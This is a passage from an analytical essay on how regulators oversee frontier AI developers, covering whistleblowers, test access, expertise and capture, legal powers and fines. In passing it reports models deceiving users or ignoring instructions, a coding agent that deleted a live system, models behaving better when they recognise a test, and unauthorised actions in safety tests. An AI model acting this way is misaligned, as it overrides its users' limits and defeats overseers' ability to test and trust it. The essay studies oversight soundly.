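Employees know things that never appear in a report. An engineer may have seen a test result that the company left out of its system card, or heard a manager decide that an escape did not count as an incident. Her account will be partial and may be mistaken, but it can show the regulator which document to demand.

Companies can discourage employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing company shares they had already earned. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing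 critical safety incidents, so a contractor or sales engineer who found the same evidence would have to rely on other protections.

The EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But most frontier developers are American, and the law may be of little practical help to an engineer fired by a company in San Francisco.

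Regulators can also look for signs of trouble in public evidence. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed fourteen specialists in security, intelligence and AI to find out how far such evidence could reveal an AI system that had escaped human control. They list twelve kinds of trace, and one of the most promising is the transcripts that users post online when a model deceives them or ignores their instructions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already collected hundreds of incidents from such transcripts.

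The method covers the period after release, which pre-release tests miss. Bollinger and colleagues cite an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug in December 2025. Laboratory tests had not run the agent in the live system, which it deleted and rebuilt, causing a thirteen-hour outage.

Regulators can learn only a limited amount from outside observation, though. Bollinger and colleagues prioritise three methods that they say do not depend on developers' cooperation. One of these involves spotting an AI system that copies itself across computers, which they rate as hard without a regulator's access and much easier with it. Many of the most informative records, such as internal logs, belong to the companies. Public evidence can give an agency a reason to ask for those logs but cannot replace them.

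### The regulator's own tests

Only a test can produce a fact that nobody has yet, and what a tester can conclude depends on the depth of access.

With black-box access, the tester can send the model requests and read its answers, much as a customer does. This can prove that a safeguard fails, since one successful attack is enough, but it gives much weaker evidence that a safeguard works. If a model fails on a proportion *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 attempts without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails less than about once in a thousand attempts. A service that handles a million such requests a day could still fail almost a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers deliberately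 look for unusual requests that work.

Grey-box access gives the tester the model's answers and partial access to the system that produces them. The developer might supply a version without safety filters, show the model's written reasoning, reveal how likely the model was to give other answers, or let the tester train it further through a restricted interface. The tester can then begin to distinguish between what the model cannot do and what it refuses to do. If the version without safety filters still fails to break into a practice network after weeks of effort, that is decent evidence that the model lacks the skill, at least with the tools it had.

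White-box access means access to a model's weights and all its other internals. The tester can retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show, calculate which inputs will break its safeguards instead of guessing, and study its internal activity while it works. This gives the best available estimate of what the model could do in the worst case, but not proof, because nobody can yet fully interpret a large model's internals. Developers have a fair reason to be wary, because every extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. They can reduce that risk by having testers work on the company's own computers or by placing evaluators inside the company.

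Depth of access matters most when a model behaves differently under test. A black-box tester sees only good behaviour and cannot tell whether it will last. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Rost is right that access to the weights does not solve this problem, but it does let testers study and alter the model's internals. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that tracked whether it was treating a situation as a test. When they suppressed these patterns, which they could not have done through a chat window, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

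A regulator that does its own testing chooses the questions and how much effort to put into answering them, so the company has fewer ways to shape the result. The company can still delay access, supply an older version or limit the number of requests. Like the company's tests, the regulator's are also limited because they are not run in the offices, hospitals and power stations where people will eventually use the model.

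### Too much to read

Several of these remedies would send more documents to small agencies, and one could object that this would make them worse at their jobs. According to Agence Europe, the AI Office had about 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. A company could hide a bad result by placing it deep in a long report.

Checking what companies submit is probably a bigger constraint on regulators than reading it. If thirty companies each sent 500 pages, reading them carefully at twenty pages an hour would take 750 hours, which forty people could finish in less than three days. Rerunning just one serious evaluation to check its results might take several engineers weeks.

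The objection is stronger against a duty to report near misses. The nineteen unauthorised actions in UK AISI's tests came from ten runs. At that rate, a developer with a thousand similar runs would have about 1,900 events to report, and no agency could investigate them all. Ten runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but the problem is plausible.

Regulators can avoid much of this by separating the duty to keep a record from the duty to send it. The developer could log every near miss and its cause in a standard form, and send a count each month. The agency would ask for the full files only when one cause kept recurring or when a whistleblower or an outside expert pointed to a particular case. The developer would still have to report anything serious in full. The Commission's requests of August 2026 work a little like this, since it sent general questions to many companies and the demanding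 ones to the few whose models carry the most risk.

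## Expertise and the risk of relying on industry for it

A regulator that asks for a company's full files only when something looks wrong needs people with the expertise to recognise when it does. Expertise is the second resource on Black's list. An expert might notice, for instance, that the developer stopped a test just as the model began to succeed.

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as building an evaluation or training a model. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a 2006 experiment, most of the physicists who judged his written answers to technical questions could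 not tell them from a colleague's. Rost thinks AI regulators now rely on interactional expertise, and that it starts to become insufficient as systems become more capable.

Interactional expertise is enough for much of a regulator's work. Suppose the imagined developer reports that its hacking model broke into 2 per cent of the practice networks it attacked. An official who has spent time with evaluators will know what to ask about how the developer ran the test, although she could not have built the networks herself. The same expertise lets her draft a reporting rule or interview the company's engineers.

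Designing a test takes contributory expertise, and so does retraining a model to bring out abilities it does not normally show. Judging other people's tests sometimes takes it too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites UK AISI research in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers gave them a larger computing budget. An engineer who has run such tests has a sense of how large the budget must be before a low score suggests that a model lacks the ability. But an agency does not need people who could build a frontier model, because testing a model takes different skills from building one.

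A few decisions need hardly any technical skill. A regulator can, as Rost points out, order a company to shut down a system without understanding how it works inside, but knowing when to give the order is harder.

The EU's code of practice lets companies choose safety measures that they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", as long as they justify the choice. This wording should remain applicable as the technology changes, but officials can dispute a company's justification only if they know what the state of the art is.

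### Why governments struggle to hire

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for senior technical roles at several employers, and a NIST vacancy notice from December 2025 gives a comparable range for CAISI.

| Employer | Base pay for technical roles, in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AISI | 126,000–175,000 |
| CAISSI | 120,579–195,200 |
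| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
| AI companies' European offices | 241,000–422,000 |

Some company roles pay more than $724,000, and none of these figures includes shares. The company figures are rough because they come from websites where people report their own salaries. EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and many receive an allowance for living abroad, so the AI Office's disadvantage in take-home pay is probably smaller than it looks. Even so, the top of the AI Office's pay range is below the bottom of UK AISI's.

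Britain's advantage comes from its pay for technical staff. UK AISI pays them more than twice as much as policy staff, while the AI Office has the same pay range for both. UK AISI's policy staff earn between $49,000 and $74,000, less than many of their counterparts in Brussels.

Hiring rules also make recruitment harder. The AI Office has to follow the European Commission's employment procedures, and Gardhouse and colleagues cite press reports from September 2025 that slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance nationalities had delayed appointments, including to leadership posts. The office did recruit well at first, and by late 2025 it was only slightly short of its overall staffing goal. But its staff include lawyers, economists and policy analysts, so the total gives little indication of how many people could test a model. National governments in the EU were recruiting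 for their own AI authorities at the same time, from the same small pool of candidates.

American federal hiring typically takes months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also points to uncompetitive pay and jobs with little prestige. Agencies can avoid some of the delay through "direct-hire authority", which lets them skip most of the usual steps. The America First Policy Institute notes that this authority covers technical AI roles until 2028, and NIST has used it for CAISI's evaluation team, citing a "severe shortage of candidates".

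A faster procedure has not given CAISSI a stable team. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). At the end of September, NIST (2026) was telling applicants that the centre's evaluation and partnerships teams were not hiring.

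Low federal pay is partly a political choice. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* describes a programme that allows salaries of up to $400,000 for up to 400 positions. The Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, is one of the agencies that can use it, but the programme is for recruiting people to run investment projects, not people to test AI models.

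Testing whether a model could help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon may require secret information, and the background checks for security clearance can add months of further delay. Citizenship or residence rules also exclude many foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the field. When an agency trains a good evaluator, she becomes more attractive to AI companies, which can offer her several times her salary.

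### How Britain recruited its testers

In June 2023 the British government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a taskforce on frontier AI, which became UK AISI that November. Hogarth said that the responsible department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and described the taskforce as a start-up inside government. He recruited a few respected people early, including Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined later and became chief scientist. Researchers like to work with people whose work they admire, so each appointment probably made the next one easier. In 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wanted to hire lived.

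Pay alone cannot explain this success, because even UK AISI's best-paid technical staff earn less than METR's lowest advertised salary. The institute could also offer staff the chance to test models before release and, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, priority access to national supercomputers. They found no clear plan for how the AI Office would get the computing it needs. An engineer choosing between the two might reasonably worry that she would have too little computing power at the AI Office.

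UK AISI now has its own contributory expertise in testing, and it has released its testing software, Inspect, for others to use. But some of its senior staff developed their skills at the companies whose models it tests. This is hard to avoid because so much of the field's work happens inside a few firms.

### Borrowing experts

An agency that cannot hire experts can borrow them for short periods. The Institute for Law & AI argues for doing this during a crisis, such as a wave of AI-assisted attacks. It says that keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at market salaries would cost the American government too much and would probably breach its pay limits. The field also moves so fast that someone who left it two years ago may be out of date.

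Regulators can also borrow expertise in less conspicuous ways. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that the American centre planned to use guest researchers and nonprofit partners alongside its own staff. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, compares several other methods. In a secondment, an expert works at the agency for a fixed period while keeping a tie to their usual employer. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under supervision, often with relaxed rules, and officials learn by watching. Advisory panels are cheap and quick to set up, but their advice depends heavily on who sits on them. The EU's expert group on AI ethics had four ethicists among its 52 members, and it dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

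Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise can make an agency more dependent on industry. If a seconded engineer designs the agency's hacking test and then returns to her company, the agency may be unable to run or update the test without her. A better arrangement would have her train two permanent employees during her secondment and bar her from working on her own company's models.

### How borrowed expertise turns into capture

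*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. Under this definition, a harmful rule that officials devised by themselves is not capture, and neither is a good rule that a company asked for.

Industry can capture an agency without lying to it. Suppose an agency without evaluators asks a developer whether its safeguards work. The developer has run ten tests, and it accurately reports the seven in which the safeguards held but omits the three in which they failed. An experienced evaluator would ask how many tests were run, but an agency that relies on the developer for its expertise may not know to ask.

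The company can also influence what officials ask, which Wei and colleagues call agenda-setting. If its engineers supply the accepted method for measuring a model's hacking ability, officials may check whether the model passed but never ask whether the method measures the right thing.

Shared assumptions are harder to spot. Wei and colleagues use the term "cultural capture" for officials' tendency to side with people they see as part of their own group, know socially or consider high-status. An official who studied with a company's engineers and still has dinner with them may sincerely come to share their view that a certain risk is far-fetched. This influence is difficult to police because she may be right.

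Officials may also have a conflict of interest if they hope to work for the companies next. The middle of the companies' pay range is about $330,000, roughly four times the $80,000 at the middle of the AI Office's range. The OPM programme creates a related problem for people moving from companies into government, because it lets them take leave from a private employer and keep their deferred pay. If that pay includes company shares, an official could gain personally from a decision that raises the company's value.

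The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a job in industry makes regulators more lenient. Von Knebel cites research in which commissioners who later joined the industry became more supportive of it during their final year in office. He also cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because toughness showed competence. A ban on moving to industry would remove the temptation to be lenient, but would also make public jobs less attractive to the engineers whom agencies already struggle to recruit. A shorter ban, limited to companies whose models the official had personally assessed, seems a better compromise.

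Some safeguards cost little. Two Peruvian regulators publish a table of the comments they receive on a proposed rule, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Canada's energy regulator pays individuals and nonprofit groups to prepare evidence, so that companies are not the only ones who can afford to do it. Both practices make one-sided advice easier to see, though neither replaces expert staff.

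### The evidence for capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from universities, government and civil society about which outcomes would amount to capture in American policy on general-purpose AI, and how companies were exerting influence. The interviewees mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, 13 described lobbying and other direct advocacy, and 10 described influence through academic research. Nine cited companies' control over the information officials received.

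The study is now a historical record, because it came out before California and New York passed their laws on frontier models and before the EU's rules for such models applied. Its figures measure how many experts mentioned a method of influence, not how often the method worked. The sample was small and included nobody speaking for the industry. The study is mainly valuable for its list of 15 mechanisms, which later researchers can look for.

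Later evidence is suggestive but limited. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants. Gardhouse and colleagues report concerns that leading American developers had privileged access near the end and too much influence over the text. The article they cite for this is not independent support, because Oueslati, one of the three, co-wrote it. Meta refused to sign the finished code, so at least one large company did not get what it wanted.

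In the United States, CAISI stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worried that the centre might soften its findings to please the industry, while others hoped that the White House connection would bring it more money and attention. By Wei and colleagues' definition this is not yet capture, because nobody has shown that companies caused the centre to stop publishing. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more support. Political control can damage an agency's judgement as badly as industry influence does, but it needs a different remedy.

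### The complaint that safety rules are themselves capture

Some critics fear that large companies welcome safety rules because the rules keep smaller rivals out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this argument to technology, claiming that legislators know too little and so turn to the leading firms for advice. The firms offer their own internal practices as "best practice", and competitors with different methods or less money then struggle to comply.

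Dickinson's main example is California's privacy law of 2018. A property developer was funding a ballot initiative for strict privacy rules, and legislators hurried to pass a law that would head it off. They relied partly on wording and guidance from lobbyists, who aimed to soften the bill rather than defeat it. The state's own assessment found that small firms would probably bear a disproportionate share of compliance costs.

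The cost argument is right that a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more. A cost of $5 million a year would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 25 per cent for one with $20 million. But California's SB 53 applies its heaviest publication duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the smaller company would be exempt from them. Gardhouse and colleagues have the opposite worry, that laws aimed at large developers will miss a small company with a highly capable agent.

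Dickinson would prefer judges to handle most new problems by adapting general law, such as liability for causing harm, case by case. This avoids guessing about the future, but the shortage of expertise remains. A judge in a case about an AI-assisted break-in would depend on expert witnesses chosen and paid by the two sides. Courts also usually act after the damage is done, so they are poorly suited to dealing with irreversible harm.

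He accepts that the privacy law gave users meaningful new rights, and he does not accuse anyone of bad faith. The scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss would call a case like this weak capture, in which industry influence makes a law worse than it could have been but still better than nothing. Weak capture is a reason to improve the rules. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be without any regulation, so it may be a reason to repeal them.

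Wei and colleagues point out that accusations of regulatory capture can serve a company's interests, since a firm that dislikes a rule can accuse its rivals of having written it. An agency with its own engineers can better judge such claims, because it can work out which of a large developer's practices reduce risk and which only cost money.

### Can people oversee systems that outstrip them?

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the shortage of expertise is partly a problem that money and good management could not fix.

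1. To hold someone to account, an overseer must be able to evaluate their conduct independently.
2. Independent evaluation requires the two sides to have roughly similar powers of thought, which Rost calls "cognitive comparability".
3. AI systems may come to exceed every person and every human institution across most of the subjects that matter.
4. Even full disclosure would not help then, because people could not follow the reasoning that a system disclosed.
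5. The usual checks all depend on independent evaluation, so they would fail together.

Rost illustrates the last step with central banks. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor, and the government can appoint someone else. These checks can make up for poor explanations because legislators, with help from staff economists, can see whether inflation is on target. If they could no longer judge the bank's performance, they would not know what to ask the governor or when she should be replaced.

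He concludes that better institutions could not solve two of the resulting problems. People could not accept a decision based on reasons they cannot understand, and they could not effectively contest the decisions of something far more capable than themselves. Political theory would need new ideas for both. He is more hopeful about accountability and the power to correct a system, which he thinks depend largely on technical progress.

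Rost's main case is an imagined AI system that governs people, so the argument needs some care when applied to the regulation of AI companies. A regulator can question a company's managers, fine them, or block a release until they show that it is safe. The managers may not fully understand the model either, but that would be a reason to block the release.

The argument is also partly circular. Rost answers one version of this charge, that he chose standards a superhuman system was bound to fail, by applying the same standards to existing institutions and getting mixed results. But he also calls the gap between overseer and system "radical" once the overseer can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the checks to work, so oversight fails by definition when the gap is radical. It remains open whether real systems will reach that point, and for which tasks.

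#### Checking can be easier than doing

The second premise is too strong, because people can often check work that they could not have done. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a little while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is the answer. Hacking tests can work the same way. Testers hide a secret phrase inside a practice network, and if the model returns the phrase, they know it got in without needing to understand how. In 2025 UK AISI reported that models could complete hacking tasks that call for more than ten years of professional experience, and its staff did not all need that experience to see that the models had succeeded.

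As with tests of safeguards, though, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. One recovered phrase shows that the model can break in, but no single result shows that it will never help a criminal, which is the kind of claim regulators care about most.

Regulators can sometimes replace a claim that is hard to check with one that is easier. An inspector could ask whether the computers an agent runs on have any connection to an outside network, rather than whether the agent would ever attack one. Engineers can answer that without understanding the agent's reasoning. But a fully disconnected agent is much less useful, so this approach will suit dangerous tests better than ordinary products.

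#### Regulators can use AI themselves

An agency's staff can use AI to help with this work. One system could read the 15,000 pages that thirty companies might submit and list the passages that contradict each other for officials to check. Others could write thousands of variations on a known attack or run the practice break-ins. If these tools improve as fast as the models under test, the gap between the agency and the models need not grow, even though an official working without AI would fall further behind.

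The agency would need to know how far to trust its tools, and it could test them by planting errors. If staff insert 50 false statements into a set of reports and the AI reader finds 45, it has caught 90 per cent of them, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be between about 78 and 97 per cent. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, and it would mislead if the AI reader could recognise which errors were part of a test.

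Choosing a supplier is also difficult, because the best tools come from the companies that the agency regulates. A model might miss the same problems as its developer, or assess closely related models too leniently. Using a rival's model or an open-weight one reduces that risk, though the open-weight model may be less capable. The developer may also have a stronger unreleased model, which would keep it ahead of the agency. Running any of these tools takes computing power, which the AI Office had no clear plan to obtain.

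Dickinson argues that no central authority, however advanced its AI, could gather the scattered and often unspoken knowledge that good rules require, such as how much risk each person would accept for a given benefit. This is a serious objection to an agency that wants to plan how a whole society uses AI, but a weaker one to an agency that wants to find out whether one model can break into a company's network.

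An agency that uses AI tools still needs to hire people who can decide which errors to plant and notice when a confident answer makes no sense. If it used AI as a reason to let its engineers go, it would lose the people best able to tell when the tools were wrong.

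## Authority: legal powers and control over what companies need

A government engineer who finds that a hacking model's safeguards fail can tell the developer, but the developer has to act only if her agency has the authority to require it or her government has some other leverage over the company.

Formal authority is a legal power, such as the power to impose a fine. A body has practical authority when companies do what it asks. Oftel had formal authority over BT but little practical authority when the two disagreed. UK AISI has some practical authority over developers, although it has no legal powers. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can also bargain with developers, even without a law on AI models.

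A court can remove a legal power in a day, but control over what a company needs weakens gradually as the company finds other suppliers or customers.

### Six legal powers

Formal authority over a developer can include powers to set rules, demand information, test models, order changes, block a release and impose fines. A regulator can use most of these powers before a model does harm. A fine punishes a breach that has already happened, so fines prevent harm only if companies expect them.

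The table compares these powers as of the end of 2026. It covers powers over advanced models and their developers, but not powers over particular uses of AI, such as a medicines agency's control over a diagnostic tool.

| | Set rules | Demand information | Test | Order changes | Block | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Within the AI Act, for instance by updating thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
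| US federal government | Only under other laws, such as export control | Only under other laws, such as consumer protection | By agreement | Only under other laws | Exports and access by foreign nationals | For breaches of those other laws |
| California | No, the legislature does | Reports that SB 53 specifies | No | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes, through its new office | Reports that the RAISE Act specifies | No | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
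| UK | No | No | By agreement | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes, through security assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly under data and cybersecurity laws |

A "yes" can still have a narrow scope. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal use. The British entries slightly understate Britain's powers. Its data-protection regulator can investigate and fine an AI company that mishandles personal data, but it could not use that power against a model solely because the model was too good at hacking.

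### The EU's powers and fines

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office usually starts by requesting documents, as it did that month. If the documents don't show whether a company complies, or if the office wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

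The Commission can then tell the company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. These talks are useful because the developer often knows best how to fix the problem, although a company could also use them to gain time.

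The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit only for developers with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, about eleven days' sales. One with a turnover of €100 million could face up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its annual sales.

The same maximum fine applies whether a company breaks the substantive rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores an order. If the fine for withholding evidence were much smaller, a company with something serious to hide would do better to withhold the evidence and pay. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

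Procedure of this kind can decide whether a fine is upheld. The Commission has drafted separate procedural rules for its cases about AI systems, the finished products. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that focuses on large-scale risks, responded in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. It broadly supports the draft's rules on access to the case file and on time limits for bringing cases, but wants stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Without that protection, an engineer or a rival company might well stay silent.

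The Commission's powers have two notable gaps. Developers don't need a permit to release a model, so the Commission has to find a problem before it can act. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules.

### The United States: a voluntary system with one hard stop

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models with strong hacking abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.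 The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that the framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks.

Ten days after the order, the government forced two models off the market anyway. It directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including the company's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way round Fable's safeguards, but said that the government's letter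 gave no details and that the flaws the method exposed were minor. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Department of Commerce tell a company, in a private letter, that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies that sold chips to China, but never one this broad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

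The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic would restore Fable worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The federal government can block a model, but it does so with a power that Congress created for a different purpose. An export control depends on who receives something and where. If Anthropic had been able to separate its American users from everyone else, the order would have let an American criminal use Fable while denying it to a hospital in Canada.

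The government has also influenced releases without any known order. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners in June at the administration's request. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that the government would have to approve the partners for future releases of this kind. However, a White House official told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

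Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers the framework voluntary in name only. That fairly describes the pressure on companies, but unlike an ordinary licensing system, this one has no published criteria and no way for a refused applicant to appeal.

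### The September pact

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks record, the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks each company for four layers of control. According to 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report from China's national radio, these are:

1. internal controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
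2. a team that keeps those controls working and repairs faults;
3. an independent outside reviewer;
4. a committee of independent directors that makes sure the company fixes what the others find.

The companies also agreed to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to meet regularly to work on common standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty for a company that breaks it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The promises may still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It might, for example, act against a company that advertised an outside review it never held. The FTC would have to show that customers were likely to be misled about something that mattered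 to them, which would be difficult if the promise concerned a control they never see.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News (*Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It may improve coordination among the agencies, but a president cannot give it power over companies unless Congress has granted that power.

### Courts after Chevron

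If Congress passed a law on frontier models, judges would decide how far it reached. Under the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what the law means.

LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024), written shortly before the ruling, explains the difference with a case about electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Without Chevron,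 the court would ask which reading was best, and the manufacturers would have a better chance.

AI regulation is especially exposed to this change because agencies have to stretch old laws to cover AI. The FTC's main power rests on a phrase from 1938 about "unfair or deceptive" practices. If an agency used that phrase to demand safety tests, it would be making a much bolder claim than one about the size of a motor. Judges would still give the agency's expert reasoning respectful consideration, but they would follow it only so far as it persuaded them.

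Congress can avoid much of the problem by granting discretion explicitly. LawAI suggests, for example, a law that lets the Department of Commerce define "frontier model" as it sees fit. A court would then decide only whether the definition fell within that discretion. This is a sensible way to write laws for any technology that changes faster than Congress legislates.

The end of Chevron has less effect on export controls. The Supreme Court based its ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from most of that law. An administration that wants to avoid a long court fight therefore has a reason to prefer a private letter to a public rule. Just Security argues that Commerce may be limited to one-off private directives unless the government is willing to consider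 broader safety rules.

### The NSA and the code-breaking research

In December 2026 the press reported on months of private talks between the NSA and the leading laboratories. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused.

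On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement that announced no pause. According to the statement, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Three days later the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to*).

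None of these accounts mentions a legal order. If the request did happen, the companies seem to have accepted part of its purpose, keeping dangerous findings out of the wrong hands, without agreeing publicly to stop. It is hard to say how much of this was obedience, because the companies had their own reasons to be careful: they rely on the same encryption as everyone else and are hurrying to replace it in their own systems. Practical authority is easiest to see when a company does something it would rather not do, and the joint statement contains no clear example of that.

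A request from Washington still carries some weight of its own. The companies had seen in June what Commerce could do to Anthropic, and the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He thinks the government handled the encryption problem well. He may be right, since officials and companies got a warning out before anyone had broken the codes. But the arrangement depends on companies volunteering what they find. Another Just Security article warns that the government and a developer could keep a covered model within a circle of trusted partners indefinitely, under a procedure no outsider can examine.

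### What a fine can deter

A simple model from economics explains when a legal penalty works. A company complies if

*p × F > G*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches and fines it, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion and would gain €30 million by skipping a month of safety tests that EU rules require. The largest possible fine is €600 million. The company therefore has a financial reason to run the tests if it thinks the chance of that fine is above 5 per cent (30 divided by 600).

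Five per cent is harder to reach than it seems, because the regulator has to notice the missing tests, prove the breach and defend the fine in court. Suppose it notices one such breach in ten, proves 40 per cent of those and wins half of the appeals. Then *p* is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2 per cent, and the expected fine is €12 million. Even facing one of the largest fines in the world, the company would come out €18 million ahead on average by skipping the tests.

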